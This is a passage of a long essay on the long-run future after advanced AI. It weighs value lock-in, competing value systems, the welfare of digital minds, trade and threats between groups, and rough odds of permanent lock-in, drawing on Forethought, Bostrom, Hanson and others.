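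Someone could instead put an upper limit on total value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is probably so small that the limit makes no practical difference. If it applies only to the value humanity adds, a common-sense utopia around a single star might already be halfway to the limit. But this view then requires a way to weigh good things against bad ones.

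Suppose good and bad have separate ceilings of the same size. About 10²² stars are within reach. If the inhabitants of just one of them lived in a hell as bad as the common-sense utopia is good, the bad side would be halfway to its ceiling, which would cancel half the value of perfect lives around all the other stars. On this view, a future must therefore be almost free of suffering to achieve most of its possible value.

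The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This makes a mostly great future much easier to reach, but it has a strange result. Suppose a civilisation contains millions of galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel them out, so that its value equals that of extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this and other problems make easygoing views implausible.

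But fussy views have strange results too. Total utilitarianism can rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this looks fanatical, and point out that someone could think the gamble is better but still wrong to take. If strange results count against a theory, they count against both kinds of view, so the case for a narrow target is weaker than it first appears.

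Being unsure which view is right doesn't settle whether to accept a pleasant but limited future for good. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one:

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three utilitarian views, scoring extinction as 0 and the best future as 1 on each. On one view, value has no ceiling and the common-sense utopia scores close to 0. On the other two, value has a ceiling and the utopia scores 0.8, but on one of these the worst future scores −10,000. Averaged across the three views, the cautious option scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. But this way of scaling the views is arbitrary. They also try comparing the views in pairs, which gives more weight to the one without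 a ceiling, and then the ambitious option is much better than the cautious one. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to make such comparisons.

### Should anyone aim for the best future?

In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader accepted that a near-best future is a narrow target but doubted that people should aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared such a future to a small island that an expedition hopes to reach. The reader instead compared society to a ship already at sea, whose crew should improve it so that it reliably moves to better waters. If the island is so hard to find, the crew will probably miss it, and good waters would still be much better than where they are now. The reader also cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction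 from the ideal.

Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb, and that he has some sympathy for people who would refuse a long shot even if it had the highest expected value. He hopes that aiming for the best future and aiming for just a better one will usually lead to the same choices. For example, concentrating power looks bad under either aim.

He also warned against treating a future as barren because it is worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one. It could still be far better than today's world, and the joy in it would be real. A permanent common-sense utopia, for example, might waste nearly all of humanity's potential and still be a wonderful place to live. This doesn't answer the argument that people should try for more, but it matters in judging whether a lock-in would be a tragedy.

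According to Moorhouse, people also disagree about how much the future should resemble us. Some think a great future would keep recognisably human values, and might find a future run by AIs empty even if the AIs had thought carefully and did nothing cruel. Others, including Dan Faggella, who writes about a "worthy successor", think a great future would have to be radically different. The first group has a reason to want human values locked in, which the second would see as a disaster.

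### Would reflection lead a ruler to the right values?

If careful thought eventually led everyone to the same correct values, it would matter much less who won. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of readers of their drafts expected this convergence. On that view, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was good and doing it.

But the argument works only if the dictator wants to do whatever is best, even if that means giving up his favourite project or his office. As Forethought points out in reply to a newsletter reader, even if there are moral facts to discover, many people might still not act on the right moral views. A dictator who wants to relieve poverty might believe that this is the best thing he can do, but carry on even if he learned that it wasn't.

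People with very different moralities already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both build hospitals. If they could redesign minds, one might create beings in uniform bliss, while the other might create beings with many ambitions and the means to achieve them.

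Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church allowed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ruler with uncontested power would face no such pressure, so his views might move further from everyone else's than they would today.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more. Two walkers who start together will still be close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection would leave them twice as far apart. But a random walk assumes that nothing draws people towards the truth,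 which is the point in dispute. If better arguments pulled every view even slightly towards the same place, the distance would eventually stop growing.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence of future progress. We judge history by the values we ended up with, so it would probably look like progress wherever it had led. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies or because liberal countries won the major wars, and these causes may not continue once AI does most of the work. By some standards, there has also been regress, most obviously factory farming.

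All of this makes convergence uncertain, but not impossible. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of arguments about convergence and about compromise between people whose values don't converge.

If there is a substantial chance of convergence, a ruler who allows open inquiry is much less dangerous than one who has slightly better opinions but forbids it. The possibility of convergence therefore does not justify the most secure kind of lock-in, where an institution bans philosophy to protect its values.

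### What might be worth fixing?

Leaving everything open is risky too, since even a small yearly chance of a terrible lock-in adds up over time. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from ever being locked in. They also suggest that people might want to guarantee some basic human rights for a very long time, and that many groups might agree to a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

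They think an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. People could begin by preventing wars and coups, then deliberate for hundreds of years and lock in other values only as they became more confident. There might be no single moment when their values became locked in.

This would avoid the worst problem with a rash lock-in, but the founders would still have to settle some difficult questions early. Because digital minds can be copied, a rule that only voting may change the law could give power to whoever had the most computers. Denying digital minds the vote would avoid this but might exclude nearly everyone who mattered. The founders would also have to distinguish reflection from manipulation, but a clever AI might persuade people of something false using methods that looked just like fair debate.

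The case for making rules permanent is strongest for rules that leave most futures possible. A ban on torture would rule out very little that anyone is likely to miss. A permanent instruction to maximise happiness would determine how every galaxy is used, and it could be wrong in many ways. But bans can also go too far. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that a broadly liberal society might forbid the most valuable things in life because they seemed unnatural or threatened public order, just as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

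The rules would also need enforcers, who could use the same power to impose a bad lock-in. Limiting the enforcers to a few clearly defined duties would help, but only if the limits were at least as hard to remove as the rights they protected.

### What would stability do to the minds inside it?

A lock-in that protected human rights could still depend on treating digital minds terribly. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AIs may matter morally, in which case frequently resetting them and testing them in some ways could make the locked-in institution itself a moral catastrophe. They leave that question open, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do.

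Some of Shulman's emulations would see a reset as forgetting an unimportant day, because they regard the saved copy as themselves. But someone who had fallen in love or made a friend since the last save would lose more than information. If the mind after the save counts as a new person, each reset kills that person.

Theories of population ethics differ widely on how to compare one long life with many short ones. Compare one worker who lives for 50 years with a series of 18,250 copies who each live for a day, where every day contains one unit of wellbeing. If only total wellbeing matters, both are worth 18,250. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 100 units, the long life is worth 18,150, while each one-day life is worth −99, for a total of about −1.8 million. An institution that reset its workers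 daily could therefore be harmless on one respectable theory and terrible on another, even if the workers enjoyed every day.

To find out whether a mind would stay loyal in a crisis, testers would have to make it believe the crisis was real. A human-like mind could be put through thousands of staged emergencies and betrayals. Resetting it afterwards would erase the memory, but it would still have suffered. It would also have no privacy if supervisors read its thoughts.

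Finnveden and colleagues point out that very different minds might be harmed by different things, and engineers might be able to design AIs that these methods don't harm. A mind that didn't fear deletion or care about its own future would probably lose less from a reset than a person would. But some philosophers think that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its work. The institution would also have a strong interest in deciding that its methods were harmless, and the minds' agreement would be weak evidence if the institution had designed them to agree.

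Most minds in such a future might be digital, so how the institution treated its staff could matter more than how it treated everyone else. Its methods for preventing drift would also make mistakes in how it treated them hard to correct. If a worker came to believe, after years of experience, that resetting minds was wrong, her supervisors might conclude that her values had drifted and reset her.

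## Would a future of competing values be worth wanting?

When several value systems hold power, no single institution can treat doubts as a fault and reset every digital worker who has them. A worker with doubts might find another employer, or a government that takes her side. But such a future could still go badly without anyone intending it, because competition may remove the things that make life good if they don't help anyone win.

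### Could a rich world have nobody in it?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways we might end up with a society that is more productive and complicated than ours but has lost nearly everything we care about.

In one scenario, digital minds gradually replace parts of themselves. Suppose an uploaded accountant finds that a specialised program does arithmetic faster than she does, so she replaces that part of her mind with it. Later she does the same for planning and negotiating. Each swap makes her more productive, and people who refuse to make the swaps earn less and can afford fewer copies of themselves. Eventually the economy might consist of very capable programs that trade with each other but are not conscious.

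In the other scenario, minds may still be conscious but no longer enjoy themselves. Bostrom suggests that people joke, dance and make art partly because these activities show others how healthy and clever they are. Digital minds might prove their abilities with less effort by letting somebody test or inspect them. Dancing would then bring no advantage, and the most successful minds might be those that did dull work without stopping.

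Bostrom offers these as possibilities. He argues that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed what competition rewards.

The story about the accountant works only if engineers can separate consciousness from useful abilities. If every mind that plans well and understands itself is conscious, replacing its parts won't remove consciousness. The finished collection of programs might also be conscious as a whole, even if no single program is. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle either point.

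Consciousness would also have to be a large enough handicap for competition to leave conscious minds with only a small share of resources. Suppose conscious and unconscious minds start with equal resources, and the unconscious ones double theirs 81 times, which is roughly how many times energy use could double within our galaxy. If being conscious slowed growth by 1%, conscious minds would still end up with 36% of all resources. If it slowed growth by 10%, they would have about 0.4%.

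Even then, they wouldn't have died out. Bostrom points out that a group can shrink as a fraction of the total while its own numbers grow, and in this example the conscious minds' resources would have doubled about 73 times. That might be enough for someone content with a pleasant civilisation around one star, provided the neighbours left it alone. But if value keeps rising with the number of happy minds, nearly all the possible value would be lost.

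### Would hard-working ems have good lives?

Constant work need not be miserable. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to judge an emulation's life by imagining how they would feel if they never saw their families again. He thinks how people feel at work today is somewhat better evidence, but it could also mislead because employers would copy only a few carefully chosen people.

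Hanson thinks trillions of ems would have lives worth living, and according to *The Age of Em*, most of them would think it good to be an em. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says poor ems need not suffer hunger, illness, exhaustion or sudden death. They would have excellent entertainment in their time off, and most jobs would be at least modestly challenging. Poverty would also hurt less when nearly everybody was poor.

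Caplan asks why an em's owner wouldn't use hunger, pain and the threat of death to make it work harder. Hanson answers in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers very well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan thinks the fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

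Caplan's reply is convincing about ems who can't leave, but if ems can move to another server, as Hanson expects, a cruel owner would lose workers. Caplan's case is also weaker if, as he expects, employers copy only humble, uncomplaining workaholics, since owners would gain little by threatening them. In a separate Econlib post, he says that if ems were conscious, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish", but doubts that simulations would be conscious.

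Ems' contentment would be some evidence that their lives were good. Employers might have chosen them for liking work, but that wouldn't make their enjoyment less real. Their reports of contentment would be much less reliable if complaining got them deleted.

On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually go extinct naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of em. If biological humans died out within a year of that, he would lower the 5 only to 4.9. These scores cover the whole future, including whatever comes after ems, so they are weak evidence of how good an ordinary em's life would be. They also depend heavily on who counts as our descendants, since Hanson includes ems and Caplan includes only biological humans.

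Biological humans would have reason to worry even if ems were happy. Hanson hopes humans could live as wealthy retirees. Caplan objects that fast ems would go through many generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, and 100 generations passed in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. This assumes each generation decides afresh. If ems kept the same laws for thousands of their years, the risk per human year could be far lower.

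### What might survive under harsher competition?

Ems would at least start out human. Carlsmith asks what would be left in a world where selection constantly favoured minds that wanted power and growth for their own sake. He thinks people may be too quick to call it worthless. Such minds would have to build spaceships and outwit each other, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. (A mindless plague could also spread across space, but it might not cope with clever rivals.)

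If consciousness comes with any mind that understands itself and its surroundings, the minds in such a future would be conscious too. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, though it may be tied to getting what one wants. Cooperation could survive because it is useful, but that might not make anyone kind to the weak. He is also unconvinced that efficient things are always beautiful, pointing to missiles and factories.

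Competition might produce more variety than a single winner would. A paperclip maximiser would fill space with copies of one object, whereas competitors might keep developing new ways to live, as species do. Carlsmith compares this to nature, which some people love and others consider full of suffering. He thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough for nobody to simply let it happen.

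Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether a world could turn out well without anyone trying to make it good. Almost any ambitious group will acquire knowledge and build impressive things. If those are good in themselves, the world will contain some value by accident. But competitors would stop producing knowledge once more of it no longer helped them, just as a person who finds books useful will own far fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

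The 2022 forum post on continuing competition guesses that a future run by AI systems shaped by competition would be about 10% as good, on average, as one in which humans stayed in control. It argues that competition makes it harder to keep an AI loyal to human values, but also weeds out fanatical AIs that want to turn everything into one thing, such as paperclips. The survivors would come from a long process of competition and diversification, somewhat like the one that produced us. Humans might therefore think of them as an alien species, and a future run by them would be worse than one under human control but much better than one full of paperclips.

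The comparison with evolution is weaker than it sounds. Evolution produced humans, but it also produced parasites, and we would think well of any process that had made us. Social mammals had to raise helpless young and live in groups, which may explain a lot of human kindness. AI systems that copy themselves wouldn't need to do either. The author thinks people could raise the 10% by deliberately creating successors they would be glad to see thrive, such as emulations or AIs that share the morally important features of animal brains.

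If value means what it does in *No Easy Eutopia*, a competitive future worth 10% as much as human control is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of human control and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would choose the competitive future over that gamble thinks it is worth more than 10%.

### How could trade make a mixed world good?

A world with many value systems doesn't have to be an average of them. Forethought gives the example of a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could get most of them despite owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

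Groups with different moral views could trade in the same way. Suppose most people want a pleasant, ordinary utopia, and a minority wants as many happy minds as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also trade if they cared about different kinds of planets, or if some wanted resources soon and others were willing to wait.

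Such a trade could help digital workers. If the majority doesn't care how they are treated, a minority that does could pay for better conditions. For example, if decent treatment reduced the world's output by 1%, a minority with 5% of all resources could cover the whole loss and keep 4%.

Some groups could even use the same resources. Suppose two groups each control half the universe, and one wants only bliss while the other wants only wisdom. If they keep their halves separate, each gets 50% of what it could get from the whole universe. But if a mind can be 80% as blissful as the happiest possible mind and 80% as wise as the wisest, they could fill the whole universe with such minds and each get 80%.

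If minds that were both blissful and wise reached only 30% of each ideal, the groups would do better to pursue their ideals separately. Forethought expects that groups that always want more will usually face this problem, because each would have a very specific idea of how best to use every star. Two religions that wanted to fill space with worship of different gods might be able to offer each other less than either could offer environmentalists.

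A small group with unlimited wants would therefore depend heavily on how much it owned before trading. Today, people who care about what happens on the scale of galaxies are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought guesses that altruists will remain about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were suitably altruistic, then one in 100 of the people competing for distant galaxies would be. But other people might start wanting galaxies once they were rich enough to have everything else.

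That is a reason to bargain early. People who are still fairly poor may accept a deal that gives them health, safety and comfort, while people who already have these things will demand galaxies. Voting could also block good trades, since a majority might ban something it mildly disliked even if a minority valued it enormously.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a possible compromise between deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who care about what wild animals feel. They might agree to protect whole ecosystems but treat the most painful diseases in them. The essay suggests that democracy, moral tolerance, social stability and global governance would make compromises easier, including for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Digital minds might add unbreakable contracts, which would let even groups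 that distrust each other trade.

### How could threats ruin it?

If people can be paid to stop being cruel, someone may become cruel to get paid. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her part of what he owns. If he pays, he loses resources he would have used for good, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show that she means it.

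People with good values may be especially easy to exploit, because they care about so much and are less willing to make threats themselves. Others would have less reason to threaten a group that always refused to give in. But they might carry out a few threats before they believed the group would keep refusing.

Even rare threats could do a lot of damage if harm counts for more than good. MacAskill tentatively gives bad things such as suffering four to ten times as much weight. Suppose a fraction t of all resources goes into carrying out threats, the rest goes to perfect uses, and harm counts w times as much as good. The value of the world is then

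(1 − t) − wt.

With w at 4, the world loses half its value when t reaches 10% and all of it at 20%. With w at 10, the same losses occur at 4.5% and 9%.

Forethought considers what trade would achieve on several moral views if people spent a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats:

| If the correct moral view has | A future with most of the possible value is |
|---|---|
| An upper limit on value, bad things subtracted first and not weighing heavily | Likely |
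| An upper limit, bad things subtracted first but weighing heavily | Unlikely |
| An upper limit on good things, with bad things counted separately | Unlikely |
| No upper limit, and bad things not weighing heavily | Uncertain |
| No upper limit, and bad things weighing heavily | Unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, only the views with no upper limit would remain hard to satisfy. Forethought therefore thinks preventing them is worth giving up a lot. It isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that the system would last, since groups that profit from threats would have reason to oppose it. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because explaining how threats work could make people more likely to use them.

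### A certain share or a chance of everything?

Suppose a group can either fight for an early decisive advantage, with a 10% chance that all resources go toward its values, or join a settlement that guarantees it 10% of them. If value rises in proportion to resources, both options are worth 0.1, where having all the resources is worth 1. If value rises with the square root of resources, the settlement is worth √0.1, or about 0.32, while the gamble is still worth 0.1.

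| How value depends on the group's share x | Certain 10% share | 10% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| A small share is enough (full value from 1% upwards) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Square root, √x | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| In proportion, x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The square, x² | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The square-root formula isn't an independent reason to prefer the share, because saying that a group's values follow it already means that the group would reject any gamble with less than a 32% chance of winning everything. But many ordinary wants do follow this pattern, as when a person's first house matters more to her than her tenth.

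The bottom row might describe a group that needed nearly all the resources for one enormous project. Most groups probably fall above it. Even a group in the row where the two options are equal would have reason to settle, because fighting would destroy resources and trade could make its share worth more than 0.1.

All these figures assume that what rivals do has no value and causes no harm. Suppose instead that they create something the group considers terrible. On the same scale, let the harm be 0.5 if rivals control everything, and let value and harm both rise in proportion to resources. The certain share is then worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, which is also −0.35. The harm therefore lowers the value of both options by 0.45 and leaves them equal.

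What changes the comparison is whether a small share lets the group do something about the harm:

| What rivals do | Certain 10% share | 10% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cause harm in proportion to their resources, and nobody can stop them | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Agree to stop if the group hands over a fifth of its share | 0.08 | −0.35 |
| Cause the full harm of 0.5 if they hold any resources at all | −0.4 | −0.35 |
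| Do no harm except to carry out threats, with 2% of all resources and each unit of harm counting tenfold | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A group that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes would usually do better with a guaranteed share than with a gamble, because if it lost, it would have nothing to offer its rivals in exchange for stopping a practice it opposes. Such trades work best when the rivals hardly care about the practice, because they would then give it up for very little.

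The gamble looks better to someone who thinks that a single torture chamber anywhere spoils the future, because a settlement would permanently leave open the possibility of one. The risk of threats is another reason to prefer the gamble in this example, because a group that has lost everything has nothing left to extort and a group that has won has no rivals to threaten it. The result would reverse if a settlement could reliably ban threats.

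Hardly anybody has a 10% chance of controlling the future. Forethought considers someone with a billionth of the world's power who devotes her life to gaining more and gets a hundred times as much. If nobody else would ever come to share her values, the extra power might increase the value of the future by about a millionth of what she could achieve with all the power. If careful thought would lead many others to similar values, she could probably do more good by improving everyone's chances than by seeking power for herself.

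### Can anyone approve of a future they can't understand?

In the cases discussed so far, someone who knew what every group wanted could work out whether a settlement was good. In an inscrutable world, people might not know what the groups wanted or whether the minds in them felt anything.

The best argument that we can judge such a world in advance is that some features are good on almost any view. A farmer in 1700 couldn't have understood a modern bank or hospital, but if someone had told her that nearly all children would live to grow up, she would have been right to count this strongly in the future's favour. Similarly, people today could approve of a world in which nobody suffered against their will and everyone could leave a bad arrangement, even if they didn't understand its economy.

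MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a society that is well placed to find out what the best futures would look like, relies on something similar. He thinks people have almost no idea what those futures are and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake, but that they can still recognise a viatopia. On this view, a future isn't bad just because it is unfamiliar, and requiring it to make sense to us would rule out most moral progress.

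The strongest objection is that the features outsiders can check may have little to do with what matters. The same farmer wouldn't have thought to ask about factory farms. Competition could also break the connection between how minds behave and how they feel. If customers preferred cheerful workers, companies would build workers that acted cheerful, whether or not those workers enjoyed anything. Karnofsky's unconscious duplicates would sincerely report being conscious, so asking them wouldn't reveal that they weren't.

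A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that harsh competition might produce valuable things we haven't thought of. Carlsmith thought this possible but pointed out that a specific outcome usually doesn't happen by accident. For competition to produce valuable lives, there would have to be some connection between being powerful and having whatever makes a life valuable.

Complete uncertainty doesn't make an inscrutable future neutral either. Suppose it is equally likely to be full of joy, worth 1, or full of equally intense misery. With MacAskill's weights, the misery is worth between −4 and −10, so the average is between −1.5 and −4.5, which is worse than extinction. Joy would have to be more than four to ten times as likely as misery for the average to be positive. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things, but a missed chance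 is worth 0, so it wouldn't make up for much misery.

The case against wanting such a future is strongest if nobody living in it can understand it either. A world might be far too complicated for us, yet its inhabitants could know how they and their neighbours were faring and have enough power to change what hurt them. That would give us some reason to trust it without knowing what it would become. We would have no such reason if even the cleverest minds there couldn't tell whether the workers around them were suffering.

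## How likely is each future, and what could change the odds?

People who dislike one of these futures can try to steer away from it, but their efforts may only work for a while. A society that wants to stay open has to keep avoiding every permanent state, and a single failure would lock it into one.

### Does lock-in come in the end?

Suppose that a civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that it can never leave. The chance that it has entered one after n years is

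1 − 0.999^n,

which is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. A smaller yearly chance only delays the result. At one in a million, the figure reaches 63% after a million years, which is still a short time compared with the billions of years for which stars will shine.

The fact that societies have always changed is weak evidence that they always will. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. But the ball settles because friction slows it down, so the comparison helps only if something will slow social change too. MacAskill thinks digital minds, technological maturity and an end to conquest could do this. If none of them arrives, societies could keep changing for much longer.

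The calculation assumes that a locked-in world never opens up again. Suppose instead that an open world has a yearly chance a of becoming locked in, and a locked-in world has a yearly chance b of reopening. Over a very long time, the world is locked in for a fraction a/(a + b) of the years. If both chances are 0.1%, the fraction is half. If reopening is a hundred times less likely than lock-in, the fraction is about 99%. The conclusion therefore roughly holds even if reopening is possible, as long as it is much less likely than lock-in.

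The yearly chance of lock-in might also fall over time. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the civilisation has only an 18% chance of ever locking in. If it falls more slowly, lock-in can still be certain eventually but take a very long time. With a 10% chance in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the total chance of lock-in takes more than 50,000 years to reach 50%. A society might lower the yearly chance by getting better at protecting its openness, but the protections would have to last, so they would themselves be close to a lock-in.

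A civilisation could also die out before locking anything in. If the yearly chance of extinction were 0.1% as well, about half of all civilisations would. MacAskill thinks our part of space might not stay empty even then. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If nothing intelligent evolved here again, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the area. Any later civilisation would face the same risk of lock-in.

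This arithmetic doesn't favour rule by a single power, because a galaxy divided among several powers with different values, none able to conquer or persuade the others, would also be locked in. If the yearly chance of such a division were 0.07%, and the yearly chance of one value system taking over were 0.03%, the division would come first 70% of the time. So even if some kind of lock-in is nearly certain, people may still be able to influence which kind they get.

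A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objected that rival immortal institutions would face natural selection, so the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. The objection is good if the institutions can conquer each other or must keep adapting to compete, but much weaker if mature settlements are easy to defend, since a less competitive institution could then keep its territory.

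### How a short hold on power could become permanent

A government could end up ruling forever even if it starts without the technology to guarantee it. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make themselves very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave Earth without falling back.

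The idea depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. A regime with a constant 10% risk of falling each decade has a half-life of about 66 years, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. If the risk starts at 10% but halves every decade, the chance that the regime survives forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which comes to about 81%. The result is quite sensitive to both the starting risk and the rate of improvement:

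| Risk in the first decade | Chance of lasting forever if the risk falls by a tenth each decade | If it halves each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 81% |
| 30% | 4% | 51% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 29% |

Some risk would probably remain, so "forever" is an exaggeration. If the risk could never fall below 1 in 10,000 per decade, perhaps because all the regime's digital minds shared an undiscovered flaw, the regime would eventually have a half-life of about 69,000 years. That is much shorter than the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

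Past rulers don't seem to have reached escape velocity. In Sandberg's data, even a secure dictator's risk of losing power eventually rises again. But part of that rise comes from ageing, so the data don't show whether a regime run by digital minds could keep its risk falling.

Values could also become more fixed over time. A group might at first secure only its own position and start fixing particular laws later. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to many more. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have already started something like this. Their constitution has helped some liberal values survive and gain power for about 250 years. If the United States develops superintelligent AI first and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces, the founders will have influenced the very long-run future even though they had no technology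 for doing so.

This makes it hard to say when it would be too late to prevent a lock-in. People watching for a machine that can fix values permanently might miss a government that only needs to stay in power until somebody builds such a machine.

### What probabilities have people given?

Most published estimates measure only part of the question:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
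| MacAskill, for Forethought | About a third | How much the variance in the future's value will fall this century, on average |
| Forum post of 2022 | At least 30% | The chance that competition keeps shaping values indefinitely |
| Finnveden and colleagues | More than 50%, and at least 20% on their most robust arguments | The chance that a society with AGI could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside |
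| Caplan | 5% | The chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand |

MacAskill's figure is an expected fall in variance, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. It is consistent with a one-in-three chance of complete lock-in, but also with a near certainty of partial lock-in. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle which it will be, and otherwise nothing changes, the variance falls by a third on average. It also falls by a third if this century is certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to either 79–21 or 21–79.

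He expects most of the reduction to come from things other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Matters such as which country leads and how people divide up space would then account for more than a sixth of the variance. His view depends partly on how soon he expects rapid change. In the short summary for Forethought, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that AI progress will begin to accelerate explosively within ten years.

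Forecasters have also estimated the chance that one power will win. In October 2024, the Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) had 54 forecasters and a community estimate of 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%. Nobody can check these forecasts until the question resolves in 2050, and even then the answer won't show whether anyone has locked in their values.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, an unusually broad survey about digital minds, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 researchers, forecasters and philosophers in February and March 2025, but didn't ask about any of the three futures. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. If the first appeared by 2040, respondents expected that digital minds' collective capacity for wellbeing could match that of a billion humans within five years.

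These numbers are an imperfect guide to the chance that digital minds arrive in time to affect power. Caviola and Saad counted only conscious systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for wellbeing, but an unconscious system could also run an army or preserve a constitution, so the numbers might be too low for assessing lock-in. They also acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who already thought digital minds were likely or important, which could bias the numbers upward.

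Averaging these estimates would be a mistake, because they answer different questions and several of the outcomes could happen together. For example, competition could keep shaping values inside a singleton.

People who want to change the odds also face two opposing risks, competitive dynamics and centralised power, and a policy that reduces one could easily increase the other. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 AI experts put both among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years, though this is weak evidence about the next million years.

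### Could people give themselves more time?

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", in which humanity becomes safe from catastrophe and then spends perhaps many centuries debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Getting every major power to agree to this in advance seems almost impossible.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests starting with something much shorter. The country leading in AI could pause frontier development for a month. Its leaders might then extend the pause by another month, and later by several more. Or they could invite every country to a month-long constitutional convention to agree on rules for AI rights and space. If a month wasn't long enough, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and keep talking. Better AI advice than anyone has now would help decision-makers choose how long to continue.

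Even a one-month pause might be too long for a developer with close rivals. Epoch AI's median lead for individual models is about seven weeks, so a company that paused alone could lose more than half of its lead, though a country's lead may be longer. Short pauses also don't necessarily add up to a long one. If leaders had a 95% chance of renewing the pause each month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting another year and only a 0.2% chance of lasting ten. For it to last centuries, each renewal would have to make the next more likely. That is the same process as escape velocity, and the people in charge might use it to keep power while claiming they needed more time to think.

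Slowing AI progress without stopping it might be easier. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that the American and Chinese governments would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because such rapid change would threaten whoever was in power. The United States could promise to build only a certain number of power stations each year, keep the promise and invite China to do the same. Each side could see whether the other was building. Secret improvements in software would be much harder to check for, and they might be enough to produce a large lead.

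Caviola and Saad also asked whether a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The average answer was 5.1 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 respondents thought it would be bad. More time could help scientists understand consciousness and help governments prepare. But computing power would keep growing during the ban, so huge numbers of digital minds might appear suddenly when it ended, and people would have had no chance to learn from a few early ones. Some respondents worried that a temporary ban might become permanent.

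### Should laws expire?

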